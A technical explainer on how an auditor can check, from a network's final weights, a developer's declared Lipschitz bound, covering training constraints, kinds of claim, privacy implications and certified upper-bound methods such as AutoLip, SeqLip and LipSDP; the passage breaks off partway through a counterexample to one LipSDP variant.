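# Verifying from trained weights that a neural network was trained under a Lipschitz bound

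## Lipschitz bounds and how training enforces them

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. If a neural network has a bound of 10, changing its input by 0.01 can change its output by at most 0.1. Developers can enforce a bound during training and then declare its value, L. An outside auditor who receives only the trained network then has to work out how much of that declaration the network supports. There appears to be no published protocol for this exact audit, though most of the pieces exist in research on estimating Lipschitz constants, training under constraints and verifying training.

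A neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix (the weights), adds a vector (the biases), and applies a simple nonlinear function (the activation). A common activation is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps, each meant to lower the network's error on some examples.

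### The constant, the bound and the norm

A function f has Lipschitz bound K if, for all inputs u and v,

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ K · ‖u − v‖.

The Lipschitz constant is the smallest K for which this inequality holds. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) uses the term this way, but usage varies. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk, Frank and colleagues, 2018) calls any K that satisfies the inequality a Lipschitz constant, and gives the constant of softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, as 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves that the smallest K for softmax is 1/2, so 1 is a valid bound but not the Lipschitz constant as defined here.

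The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a vector, and the Lipschitz constant depends on which norm is used. For example, a layer that adds up 100 inputs has a weight matrix that is a single row of 100 ones. Its constant is 10 if the input is measured by its Euclidean length and 1 if it is measured by the sum of its absolute entries. If the input is measured by its largest entry, the constant is 100, because all 100 entries can move by one unit at once. Newhouse and colleagues use the root-mean-square size, which is the Euclidean length divided by the square root of the number of entries, and this also gives a constant of 100. A declared bound must therefore specify the norm. The constant also depends on the scale of the output. Dividing all of an L-Lipschitz classifier's scores by L makes it 1-Lipschitz, but it still makes the same choices because the same class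 has the highest score.

A global Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs, while a local one holds only within a stated region. The function x² has no global constant because its slope grows without limit, but between −1 and 1 its constant is 2. Some networks, including standard transformers, have only local bounds.

For a function with many inputs and outputs, the Jacobian takes the place of the slope. It is the matrix of all partial derivatives at a point, and multiplying it by a small input step gives, to first order, the resulting output step. The matrix maps the unit sphere onto an ellipsoid whose half-axis lengths are its singular values. The largest singular value is the spectral norm, the most the matrix can stretch any vector in Euclidean length.

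On a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), the Lipschitz constant equals the largest spectral norm that the Jacobian reaches or approaches in the region. The constant can't exceed this norm because the change in output from u to v is the sum of small changes along the line between them, each at most the norm times the length of the step. It also can't be smaller, since some pairs of nearby inputs, close to where the function is steepest, change the output at a rate arbitrarily close to the norm. ReLU networks have kinks where no derivative exists, but these are rare enough that the slopes on either side determine the constant.

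### The product bound

Finding the steepest point of a large network is hard. Bounding its steepness is easy, because Lipschitz bounds multiply. If g has bound K₂ and f has bound K₁, then

‖g(f(u)) − g(f(v))‖ ≤ K₂ · ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ K₂ · K₁ · ‖u − v‖.

The Lipschitz constant of a layer without its activation is the norm of its weight matrix, since the bias cancels when two outputs are subtracted. ReLU has constant 1. In Euclidean norms, the Lipschitz constant of a plain ReLU network is therefore at most the product of the spectral norms of its weight matrices. This is the product bound, which Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call the trivial bound in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*. When a network adds the outputs of two branches, their bounds add. A residual block adds its input to the output of its inner layers, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 plus the product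 bound for those layers.

A network small enough to work by hand shows what the product can miss:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

The network f has one input, two hidden neurons and one output. The first weight matrix is the column (1, 1) with biases 0 and −1, and the second is the row (1, −1). For x below 0, both neurons output zero, so f is 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first neuron is active, and f rises with slope 1. Above 1, the second neuron cancels any further increase from the first, so f stays at 1. The Lipschitz constant is therefore 1. However, each weight matrix has spectral norm √(1² + 1²) = √2, so the product bound is √2 × √2 = 2.

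The factor of two arises because the two layers have their largest effects in perpendicular directions. The first matrix moves the hidden neurons along (1, 1), so both rise together, while the second is most sensitive along (1, −1), where one rises as the other falls. Multiplying the norms assumes that these directions align. The product also ignores biases, which can change the true constant completely. If the −1 is set to 0, the two neurons cancel everywhere and the true constant drops to 0, but the product bound is still 2. Kuang and colleagues prove that the gap between the bound and the true constant can grow in proportion to the number of hidden neurons, and much of the work on tighter bounds is meant to close it.

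### Keeping every layer under a cap

No efficient algorithm computes the Lipschitz constant of an arbitrary network, so training constrains an upper bound that is easy to compute. This is usually the product bound, which training typically limits by capping the spectral norm of each weight matrix. For a network with five weight matrices and L = 10, a cap of 1.58 on each spectral norm is enough, because 1.58⁵ is about 9.85.

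Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, so that the matrix's norm becomes exactly 1. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) introduced it for systems in which one network generates images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. In the example network, it divides both matrices by √2. With the biases scaled to match, the network then computes f(x)/2, which has a product bound of 1 but a true constant of 1/2, so its steepest slope is only half of what the bound permits.

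Normalisation would be exact at every step if the training code used the exact spectral norm. Computing all the singular values at each step takes too much compute, so developers estimate the largest one by power iteration. They multiply a random vector by W and then by the transpose of W, and repeat. The vector turns towards the direction that W stretches most, and the estimate is the factor by which W stretches the current vector. According to *Deep Generative Modelling* (2021), one round per training step is enough if each step starts from the previous step's vector, because the weights change so little between steps.

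Gouk and colleagues point out that an unfinished power iteration always underestimates the norm, because the stretch along any direction is at most the largest stretch. Dividing by this estimate therefore leaves the norm above its cap. Suppose a matrix has singular values 1 and 0.9, and the iteration starts from a vector split equally between the two directions. One round gives an estimate of 0.962, and after the division the true norm is 1.04. For ten such layers, the product of the norms would be 1.48, while the developer believes it is 1. Starting from a carried-over vector makes the error much smaller, but the estimate is still too low. Neumayer, Goujon and colleagues (2022), in *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks*, warn that many implementations enforce their constraints only approximately, and that a guarantee may need more numerical accuracy or a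 correction after training.

The error is larger for convolutional layers, which slide small filters over an image. The early papers on spectral penalties and spectral normalisation reshaped the filter weights into a matrix and took its spectral norm. But the layer's linear map has a different, much larger matrix. Gouk and colleagues compared the two norms on randomly chosen filters and found that they were very different every time. A developer can therefore normalise every layer at every step without ever constraining the quantity used in the product bound.

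Gouk and colleagues use projection instead. After each update, the code computes each matrix's norm and, only if it exceeds the cap c, multiplies the matrix by c divided by the norm. The same rule works for other norms. If vectors are measured by their largest absolute entry, the matrix norm is the largest row sum of absolute weights. If they are measured by the sum of their absolute entries, it is the largest column sum of absolute weights. Both matrix norms can be computed exactly in one pass over the weights, so in those norms the cap holds after every step, up to rounding. In the Euclidean norm, projection can leave a matrix above the cap because power iteration underestimates the norm.

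Normalisation and projection shrink the whole matrix even when only one singular value is too large. Capping reduces the large singular values and barely changes the rest. Newhouse and colleagues do this with odd polynomials, which change a matrix's singular values but not its singular vectors. Their spectral soft cap applies x − αx³ and then x + αx³ to each singular value. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 drops to 0.973, while a value of 0.1 loses less than one part in a hundred thousand. They prove that a matrix that starts under the cap stays under it if each update has a known maximum size and a suitable α is recomputed as the learning rate changes. A related method, the spectral hammer, sets only the largest singular value to the cap. It doesn't guarantee that the matrix stays under the cap, because one update can push several singular values over it at once.

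### Building the bound in, or pressing towards it

An orthogonal layer has all its singular values equal to 1, so its norm is 1 by construction. One way to build such a layer is the Cayley transform, which turns any square matrix B whose transpose is −B into the orthogonal matrix (I + B/2)(I − B/2)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. The optimiser adjusts B freely and the layer computes with the transformed matrix, so the constraint holds at every step, up to rounding. Björck orthogonalisation, an iterative method that Luo and colleagues also survey, reaches an orthogonal matrix only in the limit, so stopping it early leaves a small violation.

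Other parameterisations guarantee the bound without making W orthogonal. Almost-Orthogonal Layers, one of four such designs that Kuang and colleagues compare, divide each column of W by a number computed from its inner products with all the columns. By a standard theorem on eigenvalues, the rescaled matrix has spectral norm at most 1 for any W. Convex Potential Layers compute h − (2/‖W‖²) · W · ReLU(Wᵀh + b) from an input h, and this map is 1-Lipschitz for every W and b. Because the formula uses the spectral norm of W, code that estimates the norm by power iteration reintroduces that method's error. In all these designs the free parameters can be any size, so someone who reads the stored parameters without knowing the formula would conclude that the layer was unconstrained.

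Developers can instead add a penalty to the training loss, which the optimiser trades off against accuracy. Some penalties grow with the spectral norms of the weight matrices, and others with the size of the network's gradient at sampled inputs. How far a penalty reduces these quantities depends on its strength and on the data, so it does not guarantee any particular bound. *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* (2021) notes that a gradient penalty constrains the function only at the points where it is applied, usually around the training data or on lines between data points.

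Kuang and colleagues propose minimising the loss plus a penalty, μ times the product bound. From time to time, they multiply μ by the ratio of the current product bound to the target, which strengthens the penalty when the network is over the target and weakens it when the network is under. The product bound therefore moves above and below the target during training. For their autoencoder experiments (networks that compress an image and reconstruct it), they report the last version that satisfied the constraint. That version meets the bound, but many earlier versions from the same run did not.

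### Why Muon with weight decay has a built-in cap

Weight decay, one of the oldest penalties, multiplies each weight by 1 − λη at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With AdamW, a widely used optimiser, weight decay shrinks the weights but doesn't bound their spectral norm, because AdamW doesn't control the spectral norm of its updates. Muon, a newer optimiser, does. It takes the running average of a layer's gradient matrices, sets all the singular values of that average to about 1, and multiplies the result by η to get the update. The spectral norm of the update is at most η, however large the gradient.

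Let w be the spectral norm of a weight matrix before the step. Decay brings it to w(1 − λη). The update can add at most η, by the triangle inequality for norms, so the new norm is at most w(1 − λη) + η. Growth has to stop where this equals the old norm:

w = w(1 − λη) + η, which gives wλη = η, and so w = 1/λ.

The learning rate η cancels out, leaving a bound of 1/λ on the spectral norm. Subtracting 1/λ from both sides of the inequality shows that at most a fraction 1 − λη of any excess over the bound remains after each step. A matrix whose norm starts below the bound therefore stays below it, and a norm that starts above the bound approaches it exponentially. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) proves both statements for learning rates below 1/λ. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.02, the bound is 10, and a matrix whose norm starts at 12 loses half of its excess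 within about 350 steps.

*Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) describes Sfyraki and Wang's geometric interpretation of the same fact. Each step replaces the weights with a weighted average of the old weights and a matrix on the surface of the ball of radius 1/λ, so if the old weights are in the ball, the new weights are too. Newhouse and colleagues credit the original observation to *Training Deep Learning Models with Norm-Constrained LMOs* (2025).

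The argument depends on the size of the update, whose singular values Muon sets to 1 with a fast polynomial approximation. Some versions of the polynomial overshoot, and if one can reach a value s above 1, the same equilibrium gives a cap of s/λ. Newhouse and colleagues chose a polynomial that never exceeds 1 for this reason. The cap also applies to each matrix separately, and only to the matrices that Muon updates. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) uses λ of at most 0.2 in its experiments, which allows each matrix a norm of 5 or more. For ten matrices of norm 5, the product of the norms is nearly ten million. A developer who trains with Muon and ordinary weight decay therefore gets a genuine bound without extra work, but it is usually too large to be worth declaring.

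Newhouse and colleagues compared the methods by training three-layer networks with Muon on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and tracking the norm of the hidden weight matrix over 50 passes through the data. Spectral normalisation and orthogonalisation met the target norm strictly. Weight decay, the soft cap and the hard cap (a closer approximation to clipping) stayed below it. The spectral hammer overshot the target and began to move back towards it only near the end of training. They did not plot the penalty on the top singular value because it has no preset target. The networks were small, and for the hard cap they note that approximation errors can compound late in training, when the learning rate falls towards zero.

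### What developers want the bounds for

The most common reason to train under a Lipschitz bound is robustness to small changes in the input, including those chosen by an attacker. If each class score can move by at most K times the size of the perturbation, and the winning score leads the next by a margin m, then no perturbation smaller than m/(2K) can change the answer. Newhouse and colleagues compared two image classifiers with product bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8, both about 45% accurate on clean images. Under attack, the classifier with the smaller bound kept its accuracy for larger perturbations. Both bounds are on the root-mean-square scale, where 15.2 corresponds to about 0.87 in Euclidean norm for an image of 3,072 numbers and ten scores.

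Stable training is another motive, since capping the weights keeps the numbers inside a network from growing out of control. In control, where a network's output feeds back into its next input, a disturbance is multiplied by at most K on each pass around the loop, so a constant no larger than 1 keeps it from growing. Newhouse and colleagues also mention privacy methods that add calibrated noise to the weights, and protocols for AI safety.

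In each of these uses, someone other than the developer may rely on the number. The auditor considered here has the final weights and the architecture, including any formula that turns stored parameters into working matrices, and can run the network on chosen inputs. The auditor can also compute each layer's spectral norm far more accurately than the training code did, because the calculation doesn't have to be fast enough to run during training. The developer has not provided logs, intermediate copies of the weights, the training code or any record of λ or η.

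## What a declared bound claims

The declaration "We trained this network under a Lipschitz bound of 10" could mean that the finished network never changes its output by more than 10 times the change in its input. It could also mean that the finished weight matrices satisfy some constraint, such as a cap on each spectral norm, or that the constraint held at every step of training. The auditor needs to know which one the developer means, because these claims require different evidence and one can be true while another is false.

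### The function, the weights and the history

The function claim is that the finished network's Lipschitz constant is at most L. It is true if every pair of inputs satisfies the Lipschitz inequality, and a single violating pair refutes it. The weights and architecture determine the function, so they also determine whether the claim is true. Proving the claim can still be very hard, because there are infinitely many pairs.

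The weight claim is that the finished weights satisfy a stated constraint, such as a cap of 1.58 on the norms of five matrices. This is also a fact about the weights, and it is much easier to check, since the auditor only has to compute the five norms and confirm that none exceeds 1.58. The developer has to specify which matrices the cap covers and, for convolutional layers, whether it applies to the full linear map or to the reshaped filters.

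The history claim is that the weights satisfied the constraint after every training update. A saved copy from the middle of training could refute it, but the auditor has only the final weights. If these violate the constraint and nobody changed them after training, the history claim is false. If they satisfy it, the claim could still be true or false, because a constrained run and an unconstrained one can end at the same weights.

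The small network from the previous section, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and two weight matrices, each with norm √2. If its developer declares L = 1 and a cap of 1 on each matrix's norm, the function claim is true but the weight claim is false.

The weight and history claims can also be true while the function claim is false, if the cap is too loose for L. An example is g(x) = 1.5 · ReLU(1.5x), with a declared L of 2 and a cap of 1.5 on each matrix. Both weights meet the cap, and they may have met it at every step, but g has slope 2.25 for positive x. A cap of 1.4 would have ruled this out, because 1.4 × 1.4 is 1.96, which is below L. When the constraint implies L in this way, an auditor who verifies the weight claim has also verified the function claim.

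Neither claim establishes much about how the network was trained. Suppose a two-layer ReLU classifier finishes unconstrained training with matrix norms of 6 and 5. The developer divides the first matrix and its bias by 6, the second matrix by 5 and the second bias by 30. Every output is now 1/30 of what it was, so the classifier still picks the same class for every input. Both norms and the product bound are now 1, even though training was unconstrained.

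A change after training can also make the weight claim false while the history claim stays true. If training keeps every norm at 1 and the developer then triples the last matrix to make the classifier's probabilities more extreme, that matrix has a norm of 3.

### What the developer has to specify

The function claim can't be tested until the developer names a norm for the input and a norm for the output. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) includes both in its notation for the bound, K with the subscript p→q. Here p and q each specify a norm, such as 2 for Euclidean length or ∞ for the maximum norm (the largest absolute entry).

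For a vector v with d entries, these two norms satisfy

‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖v‖∞.

The right-hand side is reached when all the entries have the same size. A network with bound L for Euclidean input distances therefore has a bound of √d · L for maximum-norm distances, and for some networks no smaller bound holds. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the factor is about 55.4. If an attacker can change every number by 8/255, or about 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1, the Euclidean length of the change can reach 1.74. A network with a Euclidean bound of 1 may then change its output by 1.74, while someone who mistook the declared bound for a maximum-norm bound would expect a change of at most 0.031.

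A bound for maximum-norm input distances also holds for Euclidean ones, so mistaking the first for the second is harmless. Newhouse and colleagues use root-mean-square norms, and multiplying their bound by the square root of the ratio of outputs to inputs converts it exactly to a Euclidean bound.

The developer also has to specify the input domain, since a function such as x² can meet a bound in one region and break it in a larger one. For digital images, it also matters whether the domain includes values between the 8-bit pixel levels, which are 1/255 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a network's output rises by 0.01 as one pixel goes from 0.5000 to 0.5001, and is flat everywhere else. The slope between those two values is 100, but the largest rate of change between any two 8-bit images is 0.01 divided by 1/255, or 2.55. A declared bound of 3 is therefore true for 8-bit images and false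 for the continuous region that contains them. An auditor who tests in-between values needs to know which domain the developer meant.

Preprocessing changes the constant too. Dividing pixel values by a standard deviation of 0.25 before passing them to the network makes all distances four times larger, so a network with a bound of 1 gives a system with a bound of 4. Some preprocessing has no global bound. For example, rescaling every input vector to length 1 moves two opposite vectors of length 0.001 from 0.002 apart to 2 apart.

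Finally, the developer has to say whether the bound covers a classifier's logits (its raw class scores) or the probabilities that softmax computes from them. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 in every p-norm with p at least 1, so a bound of L on the logits gives a bound of L/2 on the probabilities in the same norm.

A Lipschitz bound on the probabilities does not give a bound on the logits, because softmax is almost flat when one logit is far ahead. In a two-class network whose logits always differ by more than 20, the probability changes by at most about two billionths per unit of change in that difference. The difference could therefore change by a million per unit of input while the probability changed by only about 0.002. The declared bound could also apply to the margin between the two highest logits.

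No standard or law appears to require developers to declare a Lipschitz bound, so the declaration has no official form. The closest thing to one is in ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), a standard on using formal proof to assess the robustness of neural networks. It requires a sensitivity criterion (a limit on how much the output varies) to define its domain and the thresholds to check. The threshold usually limits the total variation over a region, not the variation per unit of distance. For example, a network with a Lipschitz bound of 5 never changes its output by more than 0.5 when the input moves by 0.1. But a network that meets this threshold may still have a small, very steep step somewhere, and therefore a much larger Lipschitz constant.

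Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness and requires providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. It doesn't specify a Lipschitz bound or any other measure of robustness. The article takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. Rules for particular sectors, such as aviation, might still require a Lipschitz bound.

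### Why a classifier's bound needs a margin

Even a fully specified Lipschitz bound L on the logits can mean very little, because a developer can divide the logits by L to get a bound of 1 without changing any decision. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2022) points out that the rescaled classifier is exactly as accurate and as vulnerable to attack as the original.

Dividing the logits by the Lipschitz bound L also divides the margin by L, so the guaranteed radius stays the same. Suppose L is 100 in Euclidean norms and the highest logit leads the next by 5. The lead shrinks fastest when the highest logit falls and the next rises by the same amount, and it then shrinks by √2 times the Euclidean length of the change in the logits. So the lead can shrink by at most 141.4 per unit of input change, and no perturbation shorter than 5/141.4, or about 0.035, can change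 the decision. After division by 100, the bound is 1 and the lead is 0.05, so the guaranteed radius is 0.05/1.414, which is again about 0.035. Judging how robust the classifier is therefore requires the ratio of margin to bound on a stated set of inputs.

Béthune and colleagues also show that a bound of 1 does little to restrict a classifier's decisions. If there is a gap between two classes of inputs, a 1-Lipschitz function can separate them without error, however intricate the boundary. One such function is the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. It is 1-Lipschitz because moving the input by one unit changes the distance by at most one. They trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in a hundred classes, with its labels replaced by random ones. The network reached 99.96% accuracy, which is possible only by memorising the images.

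Developers often multiply the logits by a number, which they call the temperature, before computing the training loss. A 1-Lipschitz network with a temperature of 100 has the same loss as that network with its logits multiplied by 100 and a temperature of 1. The developer could declare a bound of 1 if the multiplication isn't counted as part of the network, or 100 if it is, so the developer has to state in the declaration whether it is counted.

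None of this applies to regression, where the output is a quantity such as a steering angle. Dividing a steering angle by 100 changes what the car does, so the bound is meaningful without a margin.

### Accept, reject or leave undecided

The auditor can test the function claim with two numbers. The certified upper bound, U, is a number proved from the weights to be at least the Lipschitz constant; the product bound is one example. The measured lower bound, M, is the largest output change per unit of input change that the auditor finds by running the network on pairs of inputs. The true constant lies between them, which gives a simple rule:

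- If U ≤ L, accept the function claim.
- If M > L, reject it.
- Otherwise, leave it undecided.

Both numbers must use the declared norms, domain and output, and the auditor has to allow for rounding error. The rule is then sound, meaning it never accepts a false claim, and it never rejects a true one. But it isn't complete, because it leaves some true claims undecided. For example, the small network f satisfies its declared bound of 1, so M can't exceed 1, but the product bound gives a U of 2, and the rule can't accept the claim.

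Here are three invented cases, all in Euclidean norms. In the first, a developer declares a bound of 10 for a plain ReLU classifier with five weight matrices, and the auditor finds that each has a spectral norm of 1.5. The product bound is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, so the auditor accepts the claim without running the network.

In the second invented case, a developer declares a bound of 2 for a controller with 100 inputs. The product bound is 40, which neither confirms nor refutes the claim. The auditor then finds two inputs that differ by 0.001 in every entry, which makes them 0.01 apart, and whose outputs differ by 0.031. M is therefore 3.1, and this one pair is enough for the auditor to reject the claim. A declared bound of 5 would have been consistent with the pair, but an auditor who mistakenly measured the input distance in the maximum norm would have calculated a ratio of 31 and rejected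 that bound too.

In the third case, the declared bound is 5, U is 60 and a long search gives an M of 1.8. The auditor has to leave the claim undecided. The low M doesn't justify accepting it, because the search may have missed the steepest part of the function. A tighter calculation might bring U down to 4.6, or a better search might find a pair with a ratio of 5.2, and either would settle the claim.

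ISO/IEC describe the same possible outcomes for formal methods in general: a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

### When the history matters in itself

Robustness depends only on the trained function. Two networks with the same weights are equally robust, even if one exceeded its Lipschitz bound for the first thousand steps of training. For some other purposes, most clearly privacy, the training history matters.

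Differential privacy limits how much a training procedure can reveal about any one training example. Let A be the procedure, D and D′ two datasets that differ by one example, and S any set of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Under differential privacy with ε = 1 and a tiny δ, adding or removing one person's data can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely. The definition applies to the procedure, not to any particular result, so a private procedure and a non-private one could produce exactly the same weights.

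Differentially private training usually computes a separate gradient for each example, shortens any gradient above a chosen length (clipping), averages them and adds random noise in proportion to the chosen length. Clipping limits how far one example can move the weights, and the noise hides the movement. *DP-SGD Without Clipping* (Béthune, Masséna and colleagues, 2023) replaces clipping with Lipschitz constraints. For a plain linear layer, the length of one example's gradient is at most the product of the loss's Lipschitz constant, the Lipschitz constants of all later layers and the size of the layer's input. If the network's inputs have a known maximum size and every layer has a known bound, the code can calculate this limit before computing any gradients.

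At each step, the algorithm calculates the limit for every layer, adds noise in proportion to it and updates the weights. It then projects the matrices back under their caps and adds the step's privacy loss to a running total. The privacy guarantee depends on the limit being correct at every step.

Suppose the limit on each example's gradient is 1 and a batch has 100 examples, so that one example can change the average by at most 0.01. At one step the projection fails and leaves a later layer with a norm of 3 instead of 1. One example can now change the average for an earlier layer by 0.03, but the code still scales the noise to 0.01, so the step can reveal more than the running total accounts for. If the projection works at the next step, the matrix is back under its cap, and the final weights may satisfy every constraint. In that case the function claim and the weight claim are both true,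 but the calculated privacy guarantee doesn't hold, because the extra information has already influenced the weights and projection can't remove it.

A true history claim would not be enough to establish privacy, because the guarantee also depends on the noise and on how the code chose each batch. Béthune and colleagues shuffle the data before each pass but, following common practice, calculate ε as if each example had joined each batch independently at random. They also leave out any privacy lost in the search for good training settings, and acknowledge this limitation. That loss comes from other training runs, so to include it, an auditor would need records of networks the developer never released.

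## Upper bounds computed from the weights

An auditor can accept the function claim if a certified upper bound U is no larger than the declared bound L. Several algorithms compute U from the weights. The faster ones treat each layer separately, while the slower ones also account for how the layers interact. The auditor can start with the fastest algorithm, stop once U ≤ L, and otherwise keep the smallest U found so far. The bounds below use Euclidean norms and hold for all inputs unless otherwise noted.

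### Multiplying the norms of the layers

The product bound covers a plain chain of layers, but many networks also have branches and pooling. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) extends it to any function built from simple operations. Its algorithm, AutoLip, goes through the operations in the order the network performs them. For each operation, it finds the largest possible derivative with respect to each earlier result the operation uses, multiplies that derivative by the earlier result's bound, and adds up the products. The sum is the operation's bound, and the bound for the last operation is the bound for the network. For a chain of layers, this is the product bound.

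If the developer capped the layer norms tightly enough to guarantee L, an upper bound computed from those norms may be all the auditor needs. For networks trained in the ordinary way, this bound is usually far too large to be useful. For example, AutoLip gives a bound of about 36 million for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012.

Scaman and Virmaux also tested AutoLip on trained ReLU networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer. With only two inputs, searching a fine grid for the steepest point gives a value very close to the true constant. For a network of four layers, the search found 6.56 and AutoLip gave 33.0. For ten layers, the search found 17.1 and AutoLip gave 19,248, more than a thousand times as much. A declared bound of 20 for the ten-layer network would probably be true, but AutoLip could not confirm it.

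### Accounting for the activations between layers

Part of the excess comes from ignoring what activations can do. At almost every input, a ReLU network with K weight matrices has the Jacobian

W_K · D_{K−1} · … · D₂ · W₂ · D₁ · W₁,

where each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron in that layer and a 0 for every inactive one. The largest spectral norm over all settings of these zeros and ones is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. It may exceed the constant, because some settings correspond to no input.

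In the example f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), the Jacobian is the first neuron's setting minus the second's. Its absolute value is at most 1, so the bound is 1. The product bound is 2 because it allows for the first layer's weights, (1, 1), being aligned with the second layer's, (1, −1), which switching neurons off can't achieve.

A network with 200 hidden neurons has 2²⁰⁰ settings, far too many to try. SeqLip, the second algorithm of Scaman and Virmaux, therefore handles one activation layer at a time. It computes the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix and splits every inner matrix into two factors by taking the square root of each singular value. One factor goes to the activation layer before the matrix and the other to the activation layer after it. SeqLip then finds the worst setting for each activation layer separately and multiplies the results. With 20 neurons in a layer,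 it tries about a million settings per layer, which is feasible.

In theory, if each matrix has one dominant singular value and the singular vectors of neighbouring matrices point in random directions, each activation layer reduces the bound by a factor of about π. Five matrices have four activation layers between them, which gives a factor of almost 100. The gain on trained networks was smaller. For the ten-layer network, SeqLip lowered the bound from 19,248 to 2,463, a factor of about eight compared with a theoretical ideal of nearly 30,000. The new bound is still 144 times the value found by the grid search.

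For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux use Greedy SeqLip, which replaces the exhaustive search with gradient ascent and keeps only the 200 largest singular values of each matrix. It gave 5.45 million for AlexNet. Wherever they could also compute the exact optimum, the greedy result was within 1% of it. But gradient ascent can stop short of the worst setting and return too low a value, so the result is an estimate and an auditor can't use it as U.

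### Semidefinite programming

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, which considers all the neurons together without trying their settings one by one. The method relies only on the fact that the line between any two points on the activation's graph has a slope between 0 and 1. This is true of ReLU and of the smooth, S-shaped activations tanh and sigmoid.

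Take a network with one hidden layer and two inputs that differ by d. The inputs to the hidden neurons then differ by p = W₁d, since the biases cancel. Let q be the difference in the neurons' outputs, so that the network's output changes by W₂q. The slope restriction means that each qᵢ lies between 0 and pᵢ, and therefore

qᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ) ≥ 0.

Now choose a non-negative number tᵢ for each neuron, called a multiplier, and a number ρ. Suppose that the following inequality holds for every d and every q:

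ρ‖d‖² − ‖W₂q‖² ≥ 2 Σ tᵢ qᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ).

The right-hand side is never negative for a q that the network can produce, so the left-hand side can't be negative either. Therefore ‖W₂q‖² is at most ρ‖d‖², and √ρ is a Lipschitz bound.

What remains is to find multipliers for which the inequality holds with the smallest possible ρ. Moving everything to the left gives a quadratic expression in d and q, and such an expression is never negative exactly when the matrix

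[ ρI, −W₁ᵀT ; −TW₁, 2T − W₂ᵀW₂ ]

has no negative eigenvalue. Here the semicolon separates the two rows of blocks, and T is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers. Every entry is linear in ρ and the multipliers, so this is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation problem for which solvers can find the global minimum.

For the example network, p₁ and p₂ both equal d, and the output changes by q₁ − q₂. With both multipliers equal to 1 and ρ = 1, the left-hand side minus the right-hand side is

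d² − (q₁ − q₂)² − 2q₁(d − q₁) − 2q₂(d − q₂) = (d − q₁ − q₂)².

A square is never negative, so the inequality holds and LipSDP gives a bound of √1 = 1, which is the true Lipschitz constant. An auditor who receives the two multipliers can check this one-line proof without running a solver.

The product bound corresponds to another, worse choice of multipliers in the same program. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) gives multipliers for which the inequality holds with √ρ equal to the product bound. In the example, both multipliers are 2 and ρ is 4. The best LipSDP bound is therefore never larger than the product bound.

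For deeper networks, the argument is the same, but the matrix has a block for the input and one for each hidden layer. Fazlyab and colleagues describe a version with a multiplier for every neuron and another with a single multiplier per layer, which needs less computation but gives a looser bound. On a computer with nine cores and 16 GB of memory, the per-neuron version took 5 seconds for one hidden layer of 500 neurons, 82 seconds for 1,500 and 735 seconds, about nine times as long, for 3,000.

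LipSDP also bounded a network of 500 layers with 100 neurons each in about 12 minutes, by cutting the network into pieces of five layers, bounding each piece and multiplying the results. The product is a valid upper bound, but it may be looser than the bound LipSDP would give for the whole network at once.

Fazlyab and colleagues judged how tight the bounds were by comparing them with the spectral norm of the product of all the weight matrices, W_K · … · W₁, which they call a lower bound. For ReLU networks, this norm isn't always a lower bound. For example, the function ReLU(−ReLU(x) − 1) is zero everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 0, but the product of its weights has absolute value 1. The comparison is valid only if some input activates every neuron at once, so an auditor shouldn't use this norm to reject a claim.

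### The variant that certifies false bounds

*Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) showed that one version of LipSDP relies on a false constraint. Fazlyab and colleagues had originally proposed this version as the third and supposedly most accurate. It assumes that neurons with the same activation must obey a joint constraint, and it adds a multiplier for every pair of neurons, which makes T non-diagonal.

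The counterexample for ReLU uses two neurons. The first neuron's input rises from −1.5 to 0, so its output stays at 0. The second's input rises from 0 to 1, and so does its output. The first neuron's input rises by 0.5 more than the second's, but its output rises by 1 less. The joint constraint would require these two differences to have the same sign.

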